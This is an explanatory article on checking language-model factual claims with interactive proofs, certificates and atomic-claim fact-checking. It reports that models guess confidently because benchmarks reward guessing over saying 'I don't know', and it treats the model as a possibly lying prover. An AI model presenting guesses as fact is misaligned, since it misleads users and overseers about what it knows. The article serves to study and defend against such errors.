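# Interactive proof protocols for checking factual claims made by language models

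## Hallucinated claims and the idea of an interactive proof

A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict what text comes next. Systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions by generating text in this way. Sometimes they hallucinate, which means they present a false or unsupported statement as fact. Hallucinations are hard to spot because they read like everything else the model writes. For example, a wrong date is stated as confidently as a right one, and the people best able to notice the error are usually those who already know the correct date.

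Theoretical computer scientists developed interactive proofs in the 1980s for different purposes. In an interactive proof, a strong but untrusted prover tries to convince a weaker verifier that a claim is true by answering the verifier's questions. If the procedure is sound, one can calculate a limit on how often the verifier will accept a false claim, whatever the prover does. Some researchers now want to use a language model as the prover, with a program, a person or another model as the verifier.

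### Why language models hallucinate

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in the autumn.

Their explanation follows the two stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns the statistical distribution of its training text. Kalai and colleagues compare the generation of text with a simpler task, which they call Is-It-Valid: given a plausible statement, decide whether it is valid or an error. Half the statements come from the training text, which they assume to be free of errors, and half are random picks from the set of plausible errors. Any language model can serve as a judge here. One looks up the probability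 that the model gives to the statement, and calls the statement valid if that probability exceeds 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. They then prove that

generation error rate ≥ 2 × (Is-It-Valid error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration by comparing the total probability that the model assigns to statements above the threshold with the total that the training distribution assigns to them. Both corrections tend to be small. A birthday has 364 wrong dates and one right one, and ordinary pretraining reduces δ, because a model with a large δ could lower its training loss just by rescaling its probabilities. That leaves the first term, which means that a model that cannot distinguish true birthdays from false ones will generate false ones.

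The argument goes back to Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which dealt with arbitrary facts, those that can't be inferred from patterns in the data. After pretraining, a calibrated model should hallucinate on these facts at a rate at least close to the share of them that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, the model should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. The reasoning uses Alan Turing's estimator, in which the share of observations that occur only once in a sample approximates the chance that the next observation will be new. Einstein's birthday appears in thousands of documents and models seldom get it wrong, but a birthday that appears only once, in an obituary, suggests that many others never appear at all. The 2025 paper extends this result to models that respond to prompts and may answer "I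 don't know", and shows that the bound is nearly tight.

The older framework uses an odd definition of fact. *Innovation* (2026), a later paper that works within it, defines a fact as any statement that the source of the training documents could produce. A model trained on Wikipedia would therefore hallucinate whenever it wrote something absent from Wikipedia, even if it was true. This definition is convenient for proving theorems, but it avoids the difficulty of formally defining what makes a factual claim true.

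Hallucination is not inevitable, since a program that looks up answers in a fixed database and otherwise replies "I don't know" never hallucinates. The bound applies to calibrated models just after pretraining, and developers then train their models further, partly to remove false statements. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations persist after this further training because of how benchmarks score answers. Most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right therefore earns a tenth of a point on average, so a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that reports its uncertainty. Of the ten prominent benchmarks they surveyed, nine scored answers this way, and the other, WildBench, gave partial credit for "I don't know".

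They propose that benchmarks announce a confidence threshold t with each question and charge t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model that has probability p of being right can then expect to score

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. At t = 0.9 an error costs nine points, and guessing makes sense only for a model that is more than 90% sure. The account of pretraining is a theorem, but the account of scoring is an argument about incentives. It is a plausible one. Still, the support for it is a survey of benchmarks, and not an experiment in which developers changed the scoring and watched hallucinations fall.

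### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, reached the same diagnosis. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched a test called AA-Omniscience, it complained that scoring without a penalty for errors encourages models to attempt every question, and it found that all but three of the models it tried were more likely to hallucinate on a hard question than to answer it correctly. The current version, which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* describes, reports a "hallucination rate" with a particular denominator:

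incorrect answers / (incorrect answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The rate is thus the number of questions on which a model guessed wrong, divided by the number it did not answer correctly. In November 2026 it was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The same model had the second-highest share of correct answers of all models, so wide knowledge and frequent guessing can go together. A month earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gave rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

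These rates are percentages of the questions a model did not answer correctly, not of all questions. Gemini 4 Argon answered about 48% of the questions correctly, so its 4% rate applies to the other 52% and comes to roughly 2% of all questions. Claude Opus 5.5 had a net score (correct minus incorrect answers) of 48, which together with its 50% rate implies that it got about 65% of the questions right and 17% wrong. It gave more correct answers than Argon but also many more wrong ones. Which model is preferable depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

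The choice of measure matters even more than the choice of model. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI gave a hallucination rate of 4.2% in its launch post for GPT-6 Astra, then changed it to 2% within about three hours. On AA-Omniscience, the same model at maximum effort had a rate of 50%. Scoring shows some signs of moving in the direction that Kalai and colleagues want. In the October 2026 version of its general index of model ability, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave a weight of 5% to not hallucinating and 10% to correct answers on the same test.

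Even a good rate on a good test is an average over many questions. Gozon and Tian (2026), in *Self-Proving LLMs*, their notes on a lecture by Shafi Goldwasser and Orr Paradise at MIT, compare the user of a model to a patient considering a risky operation. The patient may learn that one in a hundred such operations ends in death, but would much rather know how this one will go. Similarly, the user wants to know whether to believe a particular answer. Users naturally ask the model follow-up questions, but often still can't tell whether the answer is correct. Interactive proofs also consist of follow-up questions, but they come with a guarantee.

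### What an interactive proof is

Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced interactive proofs in 1985. A prover and a verifier start with the same claim x. The prover has unlimited computing power and may be dishonest. The verifier is an efficient program that can toss coins, where "efficient" means that its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the length of the claim. In each round the verifier sends a question and the prover answers. After a fixed number of rounds, the verifier accepts or rejects the claim. The procedure counts as an interactive proof if it has two properties.

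- Completeness: there is an honest prover P* such that, for every true claim x, Pr[V accepts x after questioning P*] ≥ 1 − c.
- Soundness: for every false claim x and every prover P, Pr[V accepts x after questioning P] ≤ s.

V is the verifier, and c and s are the two error probabilities. Gozon and Tian set c to zero, so an honest prover always convinces V of a true claim. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework* (Shu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) allows both errors to be as large as 1/3, which is acceptable because repeating the protocol can reduce them.

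Soundness holds against every prover, even one that has studied the protocol and lies as cleverly as possible, so the verifier needs no theory of why a language model makes false claims or whether it does so on purpose. The limit on the probability of accepting a false claim comes from the verifier's own random choices and applies to each false claim separately, including the hardest one to detect. An average over a set of test questions doesn't guarantee this for any individual claim.

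The verifier must use coin tosses to choose its questions. If it followed a fixed rule, a prover could work out all the questions in advance and send every answer in a single message, so the conversation would add nothing. Often the verifier must also keep its coin tosses private, as in a simple example from the slides for Paradise's lecture *Interactive Proofs for LLM answer verification*. Alice wants to convince Bob, who is colour-blind, that a page is red at the top and green at the bottom. Bob takes the page out of her sight, tosses a coin, and either leaves the page as it was or turns it upside down. He then shows it to Alice and asks which he did. If the page has two colours, she can always tell. If it has only one, both positions look the same to her and she can only guess. Her correct answers therefore give Bob good evidence that the colours differ, even though he cannot see the difference.

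### A worked example with two graphs

The standard mathematical example has the same structure. A graph is a set of points, called vertices, some of which are joined by lines, called edges. Two graphs are isomorphic if one can turn the first into the second by relabelling its vertices. Suppose the claim is that two graphs are not isomorphic. Take these two, each with four vertices and three edges:

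- G0 has the edges 1–2, 2–3 and 3–4, which form a path.
- G1 has the edges 1–2, 1–3 and 1–4, which form a star around vertex 1.

The verifier secretly tosses a coin to pick one of the graphs, shuffles its labels at random, and sends the result, H, to the prover. The prover must name the graph that H came from. Suppose the coin picks G0 and the shuffle turns 1 into 3, 2 into 1, 3 into 4 and 4 into 2. The edges of H are 1–3, 1–4 and 2–4. No vertex of H touches all three edges, so H cannot be a shuffled star, and the prover correctly answers "G0". Because the claim is true, a competent prover can always answer correctly, so completeness holds with c = 0.

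The claim becomes false if the star is replaced with a second path, whose edges are 1–3, 2–3 and 2–4. The 24 ways to shuffle four labels produce 12 different labelled paths, each from two shuffles. Whichever graph the coin picked, each of the 12 paths therefore has a 1/12 chance of being H. H gives the prover no information about the coin, even with unlimited computing power, so any answer the prover gives is right with probability exactly 1/2.

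One round with an error of 1/2 is poor evidence. The verifier therefore repeats the round k times, with a new coin toss and a new shuffle each time, and accepts only if every answer is right. The prover may remember the earlier rounds, but the new coin does not depend on them, so its chance of surviving another round is still 1/2 and its chance of surviving all k is

1/2 × 1/2 × … × 1/2 = 2^-k

Ten rounds bring the chance of error below one in a thousand, and twenty bring it below one in a million. The protocol is unnecessary for graphs with four vertices, because anyone can see the answer. With hundreds of vertices, there are far too many relabellings to try them all, but the verifier's work hardly grows because it still just tosses a coin, shuffles some labels and compares two bits in each round.

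An honest prover that makes mistakes is more likely to fail as rounds are added. One that names the right graph 95% of the time would answer all twenty rounds correctly only about 36% of the time. When provers are fallible, the verifier has to count correct answers and set a pass mark between the score an honest prover achieves and the score a cheat could get by luck.

How many rounds the verifier needs depends on the strength of each check, and a coin toss is a strong one. For a weaker check, suppose the prover claims that one can paint the vertices of a graph in three colours so that no edge joins two vertices of the same colour, and suppose it wants to keep the colouring secret. It locks the colour of each vertex in a separate box. The verifier picks one edge at random, and the prover unlocks the two boxes at its ends. If no proper colouring exists, at least one edge must join two vertices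 of the same colour, but the verifier may well pick another edge. In a graph with 100 edges a cheating prover can survive a round with a probability of up to 99%, and it takes 459 rounds to push that below 1%. (Before each round the prover swaps the colours around and locks the boxes again, so the verifier never pieces the colouring together.)

### Certificates, the reach of interaction, and arguments

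If secrecy did not matter, the prover could send the colouring and the verifier could check every edge. Such evidence is called a certificate, and Shu and colleagues point out that sending one is an interactive proof with a single round. The verifier needs no coins, and the soundness error is zero because a false claim has no valid certificate. A certificate that two graphs are isomorphic is the relabelling that turns one into the other. Nobody knows of a kind of short certificate that works for every pair of non-isomorphic graphs, which is why the coin-tossing protocol is interesting.

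Conversation with a prover greatly extends the range of claims that an efficient verifier can check. Building on work by Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan, Adi Shamir proved that IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of yes-or-no problems that have interactive proofs, and PSPACE is the class that a computer can solve with a reasonable (polynomial) amount of memory, however long it takes. An efficient verifier can therefore check answers it probably could not find itself, such as who wins under perfect play in many board games.

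The theorem is of limited help with language models. Its general-purpose protocol turns the claim into statements about polynomials, and Gozon and Tian note that a model trained on ordinary language is unlikely to produce proofs in that form. Completeness also guarantees only that a capable honest prover exists, not that a given model is one. Shu and colleagues tested this with Merlin-Bench, a set of 100 tasks in which a language model, with tools, has to prove a claim to a program. Over three runs, GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that preceded GPT-6 Astra, passed an average of 25 of the 36 tasks that call for a certificate and 21 of the 40 that call for several rounds of conversation. GPT-5.6 Terra passed about 20 and 9, respectively. In eight of the multi-round tasks that Sol failed, it had found the right method but made a mistake elsewhere. Shu and colleagues made the benchmark hard by keeping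 only tasks that at least one weaker model had failed, so the scores don't indicate how models would do on everyday claims, but they do show that knowing an answer and proving it to a verifier are separate skills.

An interactive proof must be sound even against a prover with unlimited computing power. Many practical protocols are sound only against provers with limited computing power, and computer scientists call them arguments. The colouring protocol can be either, depending on how the locked boxes are made. In software, a box is a piece of encrypted data that the prover sends first and unlocks later. Some encryption methods make it impossible to unlock the data as anything other than the original colour, so the protocol is a proof. Others make it possible in principle but far too slow in practice. With these methods the protocol is an argument, because a prover with unlimited power could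 wait to hear which edge the verifier had picked and then unlock two different colours.

An argument may be enough for language models, because they run on real computers with limited power. But its guarantee assumes that some computation is too hard for the prover, and that assumption could fail as provers become more capable. A procedure that has only caught the false claims of the models tested so far is weaker than either an interactive proof or an argument, because it gives no guarantee of catching the next model's false claims.

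### A verifier between the model and the user

Gozon and Tian apply this to a language model by taking the claim to be "the model's output on this input is correct". The model's answer is the first message. The verifier then questions the model about it over several rounds, and the user sees the answer as verified only if the verifier accepts. The meaning of "correct" is clear for a calculation, but for a statement about the world, someone first has to supply a standard of correctness that a verifier can apply.

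Suppose that such a standard exists, that the verifier applies it without mistakes, and that a model gives 800 true answers and 200 false ones. Without a verifier, the user receives all 200 false answers. If the protocol has a soundness error of 1/2, the verifier accepts at most 100 of them on average. Ten independent repetitions lower that average to at most 0.2. The model produces 200 false answers in every case, because the protocol only limits how often the verifier accepts them.

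The verifier also rejects most true answers that the model cannot prove. For example, if the model can prove only 500 of its 800 true answers, the verifier rejects most of the other 300 along with the false ones, and the user cannot tell from a rejection whether the answer was true or false.

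## What a proof of a factual claim can establish

A verifier with enough time can determine whether two graphs are isomorphic from the graphs alone. But it can only check a claim about when a bridge opened against other evidence, such as a newspaper report or an archive entry, and that evidence may be wrong. Human fact-checkers face the same limit. *SoK* (Kekatos, Nestoridis et al., 2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, cites Graves's study of American fact-checking organisations, which found that checkers reconcile a claim with a web of accepted sources instead of comparing it directly with the world. A protocol for factual claims therefore usually proves something other than the truth of the claim, and the user needs to know what it does prove.

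### Four things a protocol might prove

Take the sentence "Nora Veltmann was 34 when her bridge at Aldmouth opened", about an invented engineer. A protocol might establish any of the following:

- Truth: Veltmann really was 34 on the day the bridge opened.
- Support: a named source, say the Aldmouth city archive, contains evidence from which a careful reader would conclude that she was 34.
- Working: the calculation behind the sentence is correct. If the model started from a birth on 12 March 1921 and an opening on 5 June 1955, then 34 is the right answer.
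- Origin: a particular model, say the one the user paid for, produced the sentence.

Each of these four can hold when the other three fail, as the cases below show. In every case, the model prints its working next to its answer.

| What holds | How the other three fail |
|---|---|
| Truth only | She was 34, but the archive wrongly gives 1919 as her year of birth. The model's working is "1955 − 1919 = 34", and the provider had sent the request to a cheaper model than the one it advertised. |
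| Support only | She was 36, but a clerk miscopied her date of birth, so the archive implies 34. The model's working is "1955 − 1919 = 34", and it was the cheaper model. |
| Working only | The cheaper model misremembered her year of birth as 1921 and correctly calculated 1955 − 1921 = 34. She was 36, as the archive implies. |
| Origin only | The advertised model produced the sentence, with the working "1955 − 1919 = 34". She was 36, as the archive implies. |

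An answer that has the source's support and correct working is guaranteed to be true only if the source is right. Suppose that mistakes in the archive support six of the 200 false answers in the earlier example. Repeating the protocol would stop almost all of the other 194, but the six can pass every time, because the protocol tests only whether the archive supports them. Stopping those six would require a more accurate archive.

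Working is the easiest of the four to prove because it is mathematics, but someone still has to check that the mathematics matches the sentence. Le Duc and Liberti (2025), in *Mathematics with large language models as provers and verifiers*, had one copy of GPT-5 propose proofs of theorems and another criticise them. The model then translated the accepted proof into Lean, which checks every step of a formal proof. Lean does not check whether the formal theorem is the one the user asked about, so a person had to compare the premises and conclusion of the two versions. Even if that comparison is correct, the guarantee covers only the formal proof, and the proof in ordinary language may still be wrong.

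The same gap exists when a model translates a factual claim into a logical formula for a program to test. If the translation is wrong, the program gives a correct answer about the wrong formula. Kekatos and colleagues call the result a "confidently wrong certificate" and consider it worse than no certificate, since it survives scrutiny that a bare prediction would not. The risk is smaller when the claim is mostly arithmetic. They report that VeriFin, a system that tests financial claims against company filings, accepted none of 600 incorrect claims, while the methods it was compared with accepted between 6 and 92. That is a good test result but not a proven bound, and zero out of 600 is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 0.5% on claims of the same kind.

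### Proofs that a particular model produced the output

Customers who pay to use a language model over the internet can't see which model is running. A provider could save money by substituting a smaller model, storing the model's numbers less precisely or cutting short its reasoning, and the customer would have trouble noticing from the text alone. Cryptographic proofs of inference (the running of a trained model) address this problem.

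*DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that proves that a whole response is the genuine output of a specified model. One of its main components is the sum-check protocol, which Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan devised in the work that led to IP = PSPACE. The classical theory applies almost directly here because a language model's computation is a long series of arithmetic operations. The system proves about 174 tokens (words or pieces of words) per minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Gemma 3, and the customer can verify the proof in 1 to 3.7 seconds. Spreading the work over several machines raises the speed to up to 1,855 tokens per minute. GPT-2 dates from 2019, and both models are far smaller than the ones most people now use.

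*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) is designed for commercial models whose owners want to keep them secret. The provider first publishes a cryptographic commitment to the model and its settings, which works like the locked boxes in the colouring protocol. With each later proof, the provider proves that it holds a record of a computation that fits the commitment and that generated this response to this request. It also proves that the share of the computation outside numerical tolerance and the share of tokens that break the rule for choosing the next token are each below a public threshold. Both thresholds are one half by default, so a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every response and still pass. Lower thresholds are possible but take more work to prove.

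None of this shows whether Veltmann was 34. Song explicitly excludes the truth of what external tools return, so the proof would still be valid if the model had retrieved her age from a corrupted database. A proof can also be valid when the error comes from the model itself. DeepSeek-V3 gave three wrong birthdays for Adam Tauman Kalai, and its provider could have attached a valid proof of inference to each one.

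### Splitting a text into atomic claims

Support is a more useful target for factual claims, but a paragraph is too large a unit to test for it. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, found that a sentence by the ChatGPT of the time contained 4.4 pieces of information on average, and that 40% of its sentences mixed supported and unsupported ones. They therefore split each text into atomic claims and calculated

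score = (atomic claims that the source supports) / (all atomic claims in the text)

FActScore is designed to measure what percentage of the claims in a model's text are supported by a given source, not whether they are true everywhere and for everyone. The score rests on three assumptions: nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a claim, all claims matter equally, and the source does not contradict itself. Models were asked to write biographies of 183 people, which were checked against Wikipedia, because this task comes close to meeting those assumptions. ChatGPT scored 58%, and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, scored 71%.

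Most later systems follow a similar procedure. In *Facts&Evidence* (2025), a tool for checking machine-written text, it has four steps:

1. A language model splits the text into sentences and the sentences into atomic claims.
2. The model rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone. "Headaches are a common side effect of this treatment" is useless as a search query until the name of the treatment replaces "this treatment".
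3. A search engine finds web pages, and a second program picks out the most relevant passages.
4. A language model decides whether each passage supports the claim.

A verifier can then work through the whole list or, if it is long, a random sample.

Splitting a claim into parts helps because a false part can go unnoticed among true ones. *CREDENCE* (2026) gives the example of a claim that a gene variant has two chemical effects on nerve cells and causes some of the cells to degenerate. The evidence supported the two chemical effects but contradicted the degeneration. An automatic judge accepted the whole claim, but rejected the false part after the claim was split. In tests of *Facts&Evidence* on ChatGPT's text, removing the splitting step lowered the F1 score to 0.40, compared with 0.68 for the best setting in the same comparison. F1 combines the share of errors caught with the share of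 alarms that were right.

Every step can also go wrong. Of 30 mistakes the tool made, 16 came from the search, 8 from badly formed atomic claims and 6 from the final judgement. The tests used GPT-3.5, and a current language model would presumably judge better, but it would still need the right passage and a properly formed claim. Some atomic claims are neither true nor false. *DecMetrics* (2025) gives the example "Betacyanin is like a superhero cape". A splitter has to produce this claim if the original text contains the comparison, but no evidence could confirm or refute it.

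### A biography in five sentences

Suppose a model writes this about the invented engineer:

> Nora Veltmann was 34 when her bridge at Aldmouth opened. It was the longest concrete arch in the country until 1961. A year later she quarrelled with the city council and moved to Canada. No court ever held her responsible for the bridge's partial collapse. She was the finest bridge builder of her generation.

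The reference record consists of the city archive and a current engineering handbook. Both are accurate. A splitter might produce six atomic claims.

| Atomic claim | Comparison with the record |
|---|---|
| Nora Veltmann was 34 when the Aldmouth bridge opened. | Supported: the archive has both dates. |
| The Aldmouth bridge was the longest concrete arch in the country. | Not supported: the handbook lists a longer one. |
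| Veltmann quarrelled with the Aldmouth city council in 1956. | Supported: the archive has the letters. |
| Veltmann moved to Canada in 1956. | Supported: the archive has her notice of departure. |
| No court held Veltmann responsible for the partial collapse of the Aldmouth bridge. | Supported: the archive has a full list of court cases about the bridge. |
| Veltmann was the finest bridge builder of her generation. | Not supported: this is an opinion. |

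The claim about the longest arch fails only because the splitter dropped "until 1961". The original sentence was true because the longer bridge opened that year. Dropping a qualifier can also hide an error. If the biography had wrongly said "until 1971", the splitter would have removed the false date, and a verifier with a handbook from 1955 would have accepted the rest. The protocol might be sound for every item on its list and still miss this error, because the date was never on the list.

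*TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) illustrates the same problem with the statement that France has 64.5 million people "as of 2026", excluding its overseas departments. Splitting the statement into the smallest possible claims produces "France has a population of 64.5 million", which omits the date and the exclusion. If the statement is kept whole, an error in the year alone makes all of it count as wrong. The paper's method attaches the date and the exclusion to the central claim as labelled qualifiers, so the judge can mark each one right or wrong separately.

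"A year later" is ambiguous. Here it means 1956, a year after the opening, but a program could count from 1961, the nearest date in the text, and pick 1962. That would turn two supported claims into unsupported ones. Kekatos and colleagues point out that even a program that resolves every pronoun and date correctly may leave unclear which period, population or version of the statistics a claim refers to. None of the works they surveyed gives a criterion for when splitting a claim preserves its truth.

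The sentence about Canada has a different fault. Most readers will conclude that Veltmann left because of the quarrel, but according to the archive, she sailed in May and the quarrel began by letter in October, over unpaid fees. *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* (Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao, 2026) uses a similar example, in which a man "had a fight" with a woman "and decided to break up with her". Readers assume that the fight came first and contributed to the decision. In logic, however, "A and B" is true whenever A and B are both true, regardless of the order in which they happened. Leaving the sentence unsplit would not help if the verifier then applied ordinary logic to it.

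The sentence about the courts is true because nobody ever brought a case. The same archive contains the report of a government inquiry that blamed her calculations for the collapse. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) calls evidence an "undercutter" if it supports a claim when read alone but no longer supports it once the missing context is added.

The biography scores 4 out of 6, or 67%. One failure is a true statement that the splitter damaged, and the other is an opinion. Both misleading sentences pass in full. Chan and colleagues suggest having a language model list the conclusions that readers would probably draw from a claim, such as "she left because of the quarrel", and checking those too. This seems sensible, but they ran no experiment, and the model might omit the conclusion that matters or invent one that nobody would draw.

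### How well automatic checks agree with people

People don't always agree on whether a source supports a claim. When Min and colleagues had two annotators label the same atomic claims, the labels matched in 88% to 96% of cases, depending on which model had written the text. An automatic version of the procedure estimated the models' overall scores with an error below 2%.

Liu and colleagues tested their method on 157 of the ChatGPT biographies from that project. Its scores correlated with the human scores at about 0.9 and differed from them by about eight percentage points on average. Both results concern averages over many claims, where a wrongly accepted claim and a wrongly rejected one cancel out.

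*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) audits how well VeriScore judges individual claims. VeriScore, a 2024 successor to FActScore, extracts only verifiable claims and compares each with ten web search results. Two of the researchers labelled 300 claims without seeing VeriScore's answers. VeriScore agreed with their consensus on 84% of claims, and the two researchers agreed with each other on 78%. On the claims where the two researchers agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of those it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected.

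Soundness and completeness are measured over the false claims and the true claims, respectively, while these percentages are measured over the claims VeriScore rejected and accepted. They can be roughly converted. If VeriScore had accepted 100 claims and rejected 100, it would have accepted 3 of the 68 unsupported claims, about 4%, and rejected 35 of the 132 supported ones, about 27%. It would therefore err mostly by rejecting supported claims, but it would be useful for many purposes. The 4% is still not a soundness error, because it comes from the ordinary output of a small model and its fine-tuned variants. A prover that searched for claims VeriScore wrongly accepts could succeed much more often.

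Whether a claim counts as supported also depends on the source used to check it. When Amatya and colleagues checked the same biographies against each person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, the share of supported claims in the longer biographies fell by about twenty percentage points. The Wikipedia articles did not support most of the claims that web search had supported.

### A small checker between the model and the user

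Some designs let language models do the splitting and judging, then check their output with a small, trusted program. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) uses Lean for this. Each answer comes with a certificate, a file containing the data and a formal proof that the answer passed a stated test. The user's software can recheck the certificate in less than a second, without access to the model.

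One kind of certificate concerns support. A language model splits the answer into atomic claims and gives each a weight. Another model reads every pair of a claim and a retrieved passage, and outputs three numbers that add up to one: how far the passage supports the claim, how far it contradicts it, and how far it does neither. For each claim, the system takes the highest support score and the highest contradiction score from any passage and compares each with a threshold. The claim then counts as supported, contradicted, contested (both scores are high) or unknown (neither is). The system releases the answer only if

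- the supported claims carry at least a set share of the total weight, and
- the contradicted and contested claims together carry no more than another set share.

The second condition catches errors that an average would hide. In Koomullil's example, an answer recommends a drug and claims that the patient's kidney function is within the permitted range, which contradicts the drug's official label. If the answer makes 20 equally weighted claims and the other 19 have support, it scores 95%. With a limit of 2% on contradicted and contested claims, the system would block it.

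Lean verifies that the system applied these rules correctly to the numbers it received. For everything else, the certificate names what it takes on trust:

- Lean's own core and three standard logical axioms.
- Some mathematical theorems that Koomullil has not yet proved in Lean in the required form.
- Cryptographic assumptions, for example that nobody can find two files with the same digital fingerprint.
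- Judgements by models or people, which Koomullil calls oracles because the checker, like a computation that queries a database, has to use their answers as they come.

More work on the software could remove the mathematical and cryptographic assumptions, but not the oracles. The support certificate depends on two oracle assumptions: that the support and contradiction scores are correct for every pair, and that the list of atomic claims faithfully represents the answer. A dishonest splitter could leave out the one claim that the evidence contradicts. To guard against this, the design rejoins the claims, puts the result and the original answer into a standard form, and rejects the list if the two differ. It still relies on the oracle for whether the two have the same meaning.

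Koomullil distinguishes computational verification, which his system performs, from semantic verification, which would establish that a diagnosis or a legal argument is right. He does not attempt the second. Of the four targets, the certificate proves the working but assumes support. In a test on questions about Wikipedia articles, the system caught every contradiction he had inserted and wrongly blocked 6.4% of sound answers. A simpler method based on text similarity had to block 26.6% of sound answers to catch every contradiction. These figures come from the fifth version of the test, after he had revised some of the hypotheses. The system cannot detect a hallucination that agrees with a corrupted collection of documents.

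### Making claims easy to verify

A forum post, *Designing AI factual claims for “easy verification”*, proposes relying less on automatic judgement. When asked about a fact, the AI would find a primary source, quote it exactly and at enough length to be understood, and name the person who wrote it. One click would open the full document at that passage, and a fast, simple AI would confirm that the quotation matches the original. For Veltmann's age, the reply would quote the register of births and a newspaper report of the opening. It would label the number 34 as the AI's own inference, because neither document contains it.

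The division of labour is attractive because comparing a quotation with a document requires no judgement, so an ordinary program could do it without error. The user, who has the evidence on the screen, decides what the quotation means. Naming the authors also lets the user know whom to hold responsible. But an exact quotation can still mislead, as the list of court cases does, and a user who sees only the passages the AI has chosen may never learn of the inquiry.

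One commenter objected that the method works only if somebody has already written the fact down in a form the user can follow. The author agreed that people mostly want summaries and explanations, and suggested that the AI write these from retrieved sources and then trace each claim to a source. Copyright is another obstacle. According to a commenter, Anthropic's instructions to Claude at the time forbade quotations longer than about 15 words from web pages.

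### Claims that fall outside

Some statements have no source that could settle them. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) suggests that evaluators could still hold AI systems to a standard of truthfulness by penalising "negligent falsehoods", statements that an AI system could feasibly have recognised as unacceptably likely to be false. This standard doesn't depend on what the system believes. Its beliefs would be hard to establish, and a standard based on them would excuse a system that had come to believe convenient falsehoods.

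Contested judgements are the hardest case. Economists disagree about how minimum wages affect employment, perhaps without any of them making an obvious mistake. Evans and colleagues propose that when evaluators can't settle a question, they should judge how confidently the AI speaks. Under this proposal, it would be negligent for the AI to state outright that a high minimum wage does not reduce employment, but acceptable for it to present that view as its own reading of the evidence and add that many people disagree. Even "It seems to me that the Earth is flat" would be acceptable if the AI added that almost every scientist disagrees.

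This lets a verifier test how a claim is worded, but a falsehood passes if it is worded cautiously enough. Evans and colleagues also worry that AI systems would load every statement with caveats, though they expect users to prefer systems that don't. A proof protocol would do better to replace the disputed claim with a related one that has an answer. For example, a verifier can check the record for whether most economists in a particular survey expect job losses, or whether a particular critic called Veltmann the finest bridge builder of her generation. The guarantee then covers the survey result or the critic's words, but not the AI's choice of that survey over another.

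A proof can establish a vague statement only after someone makes it precise. "It will happen around 2 pm" may be acceptable if the event happens at 2.10 and unacceptable if it happens at 3.30, but the sentence does not specify the cutoff. A protocol would need an agreed range, such as 1.45 to 2.15, before the first question. "Unemployment is falling" likewise needs a period and a particular release of the statistics.

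The remaining facts have no accessible record. Veltmann may have built dams in a stream as a child, but if nobody wrote it down, or if the only letter about it is in a private collection, the verifier has nothing to compare the claim with. Checkers often treat a missing record as evidence that a claim is false. Min and colleagues examined 30 claims by PerplexityAI that annotators had marked as unsupported. For about a quarter of them, the problem was often that Wikipedia didn't mention something it should have mentioned if it were true. One was the claim that an actor had given money to charity, which may well be correct. Amatya and colleagues found that VeriScore also gives the same label to false claims and to true claims with no retrieved support. A verifier can stay sound for claims with no accessible record by rejecting them all, but it cannot be complete, because even an honest prover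 has no evidence to show.

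## How random checks limit the acceptance of false claims

If the record covers every part of a claim, a verifier can settle the claim by checking every part. Long claims have too many parts for that, so the verifier must decide whether a limited number of successful checks justifies accepting the whole claim. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) gives a rule for this decision and proves a limit on how often the rule accepts a false claim. The prover is a language model and the verifier is a person. The rule is easiest to understand if we assume that the verifier carries out every check correctly, although real people misread things and get tired.

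### A conference schedule

Their running example is a conference schedule. A language model proposes the schedule and claims that it has no conflicts. The organiser has records of when each speaker and each room is available. Before asking the model anything, the organiser lists everything that must hold for the claim to be true:

- Each session takes place when its speakers and its room are available.
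- No two overlapping sessions share a speaker.
- No two overlapping sessions share a room.

For ten sessions, the list has 100 requirements: one for each session's availability, and two (speakers and rooms) for each of the 45 pairs of sessions.

In each round, the organiser draws one requirement at random, each equally likely, and asks the model to point to the relevant entries. The check passes only if those entries match the records and the requirement holds. Suppose the organiser draws the requirement that Lee's two sessions must not overlap. Lee gives a keynote from 10:00 to 10:30 and sits on a panel from 10:15 to 10:45, so the check fails whatever the model replies. If the model gives a false, later start time for the panel, the check fails because the answer doesn't match the records.

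One failure is enough to reject the claim, but one pass proves little, as with a single edge in the colouring protocol. A schedule with a conflict breaks at least one of the J requirements on the list, so a false claim passes a check with a probability of at most

q = 1 − 1/J

The false-pass bound is the highest probability that a false claim passes a round of checking. For 100 requirements, it is 0.99. The bound holds in every round and after any conversation, because nothing the model has written affects which requirement is randomly drawn.

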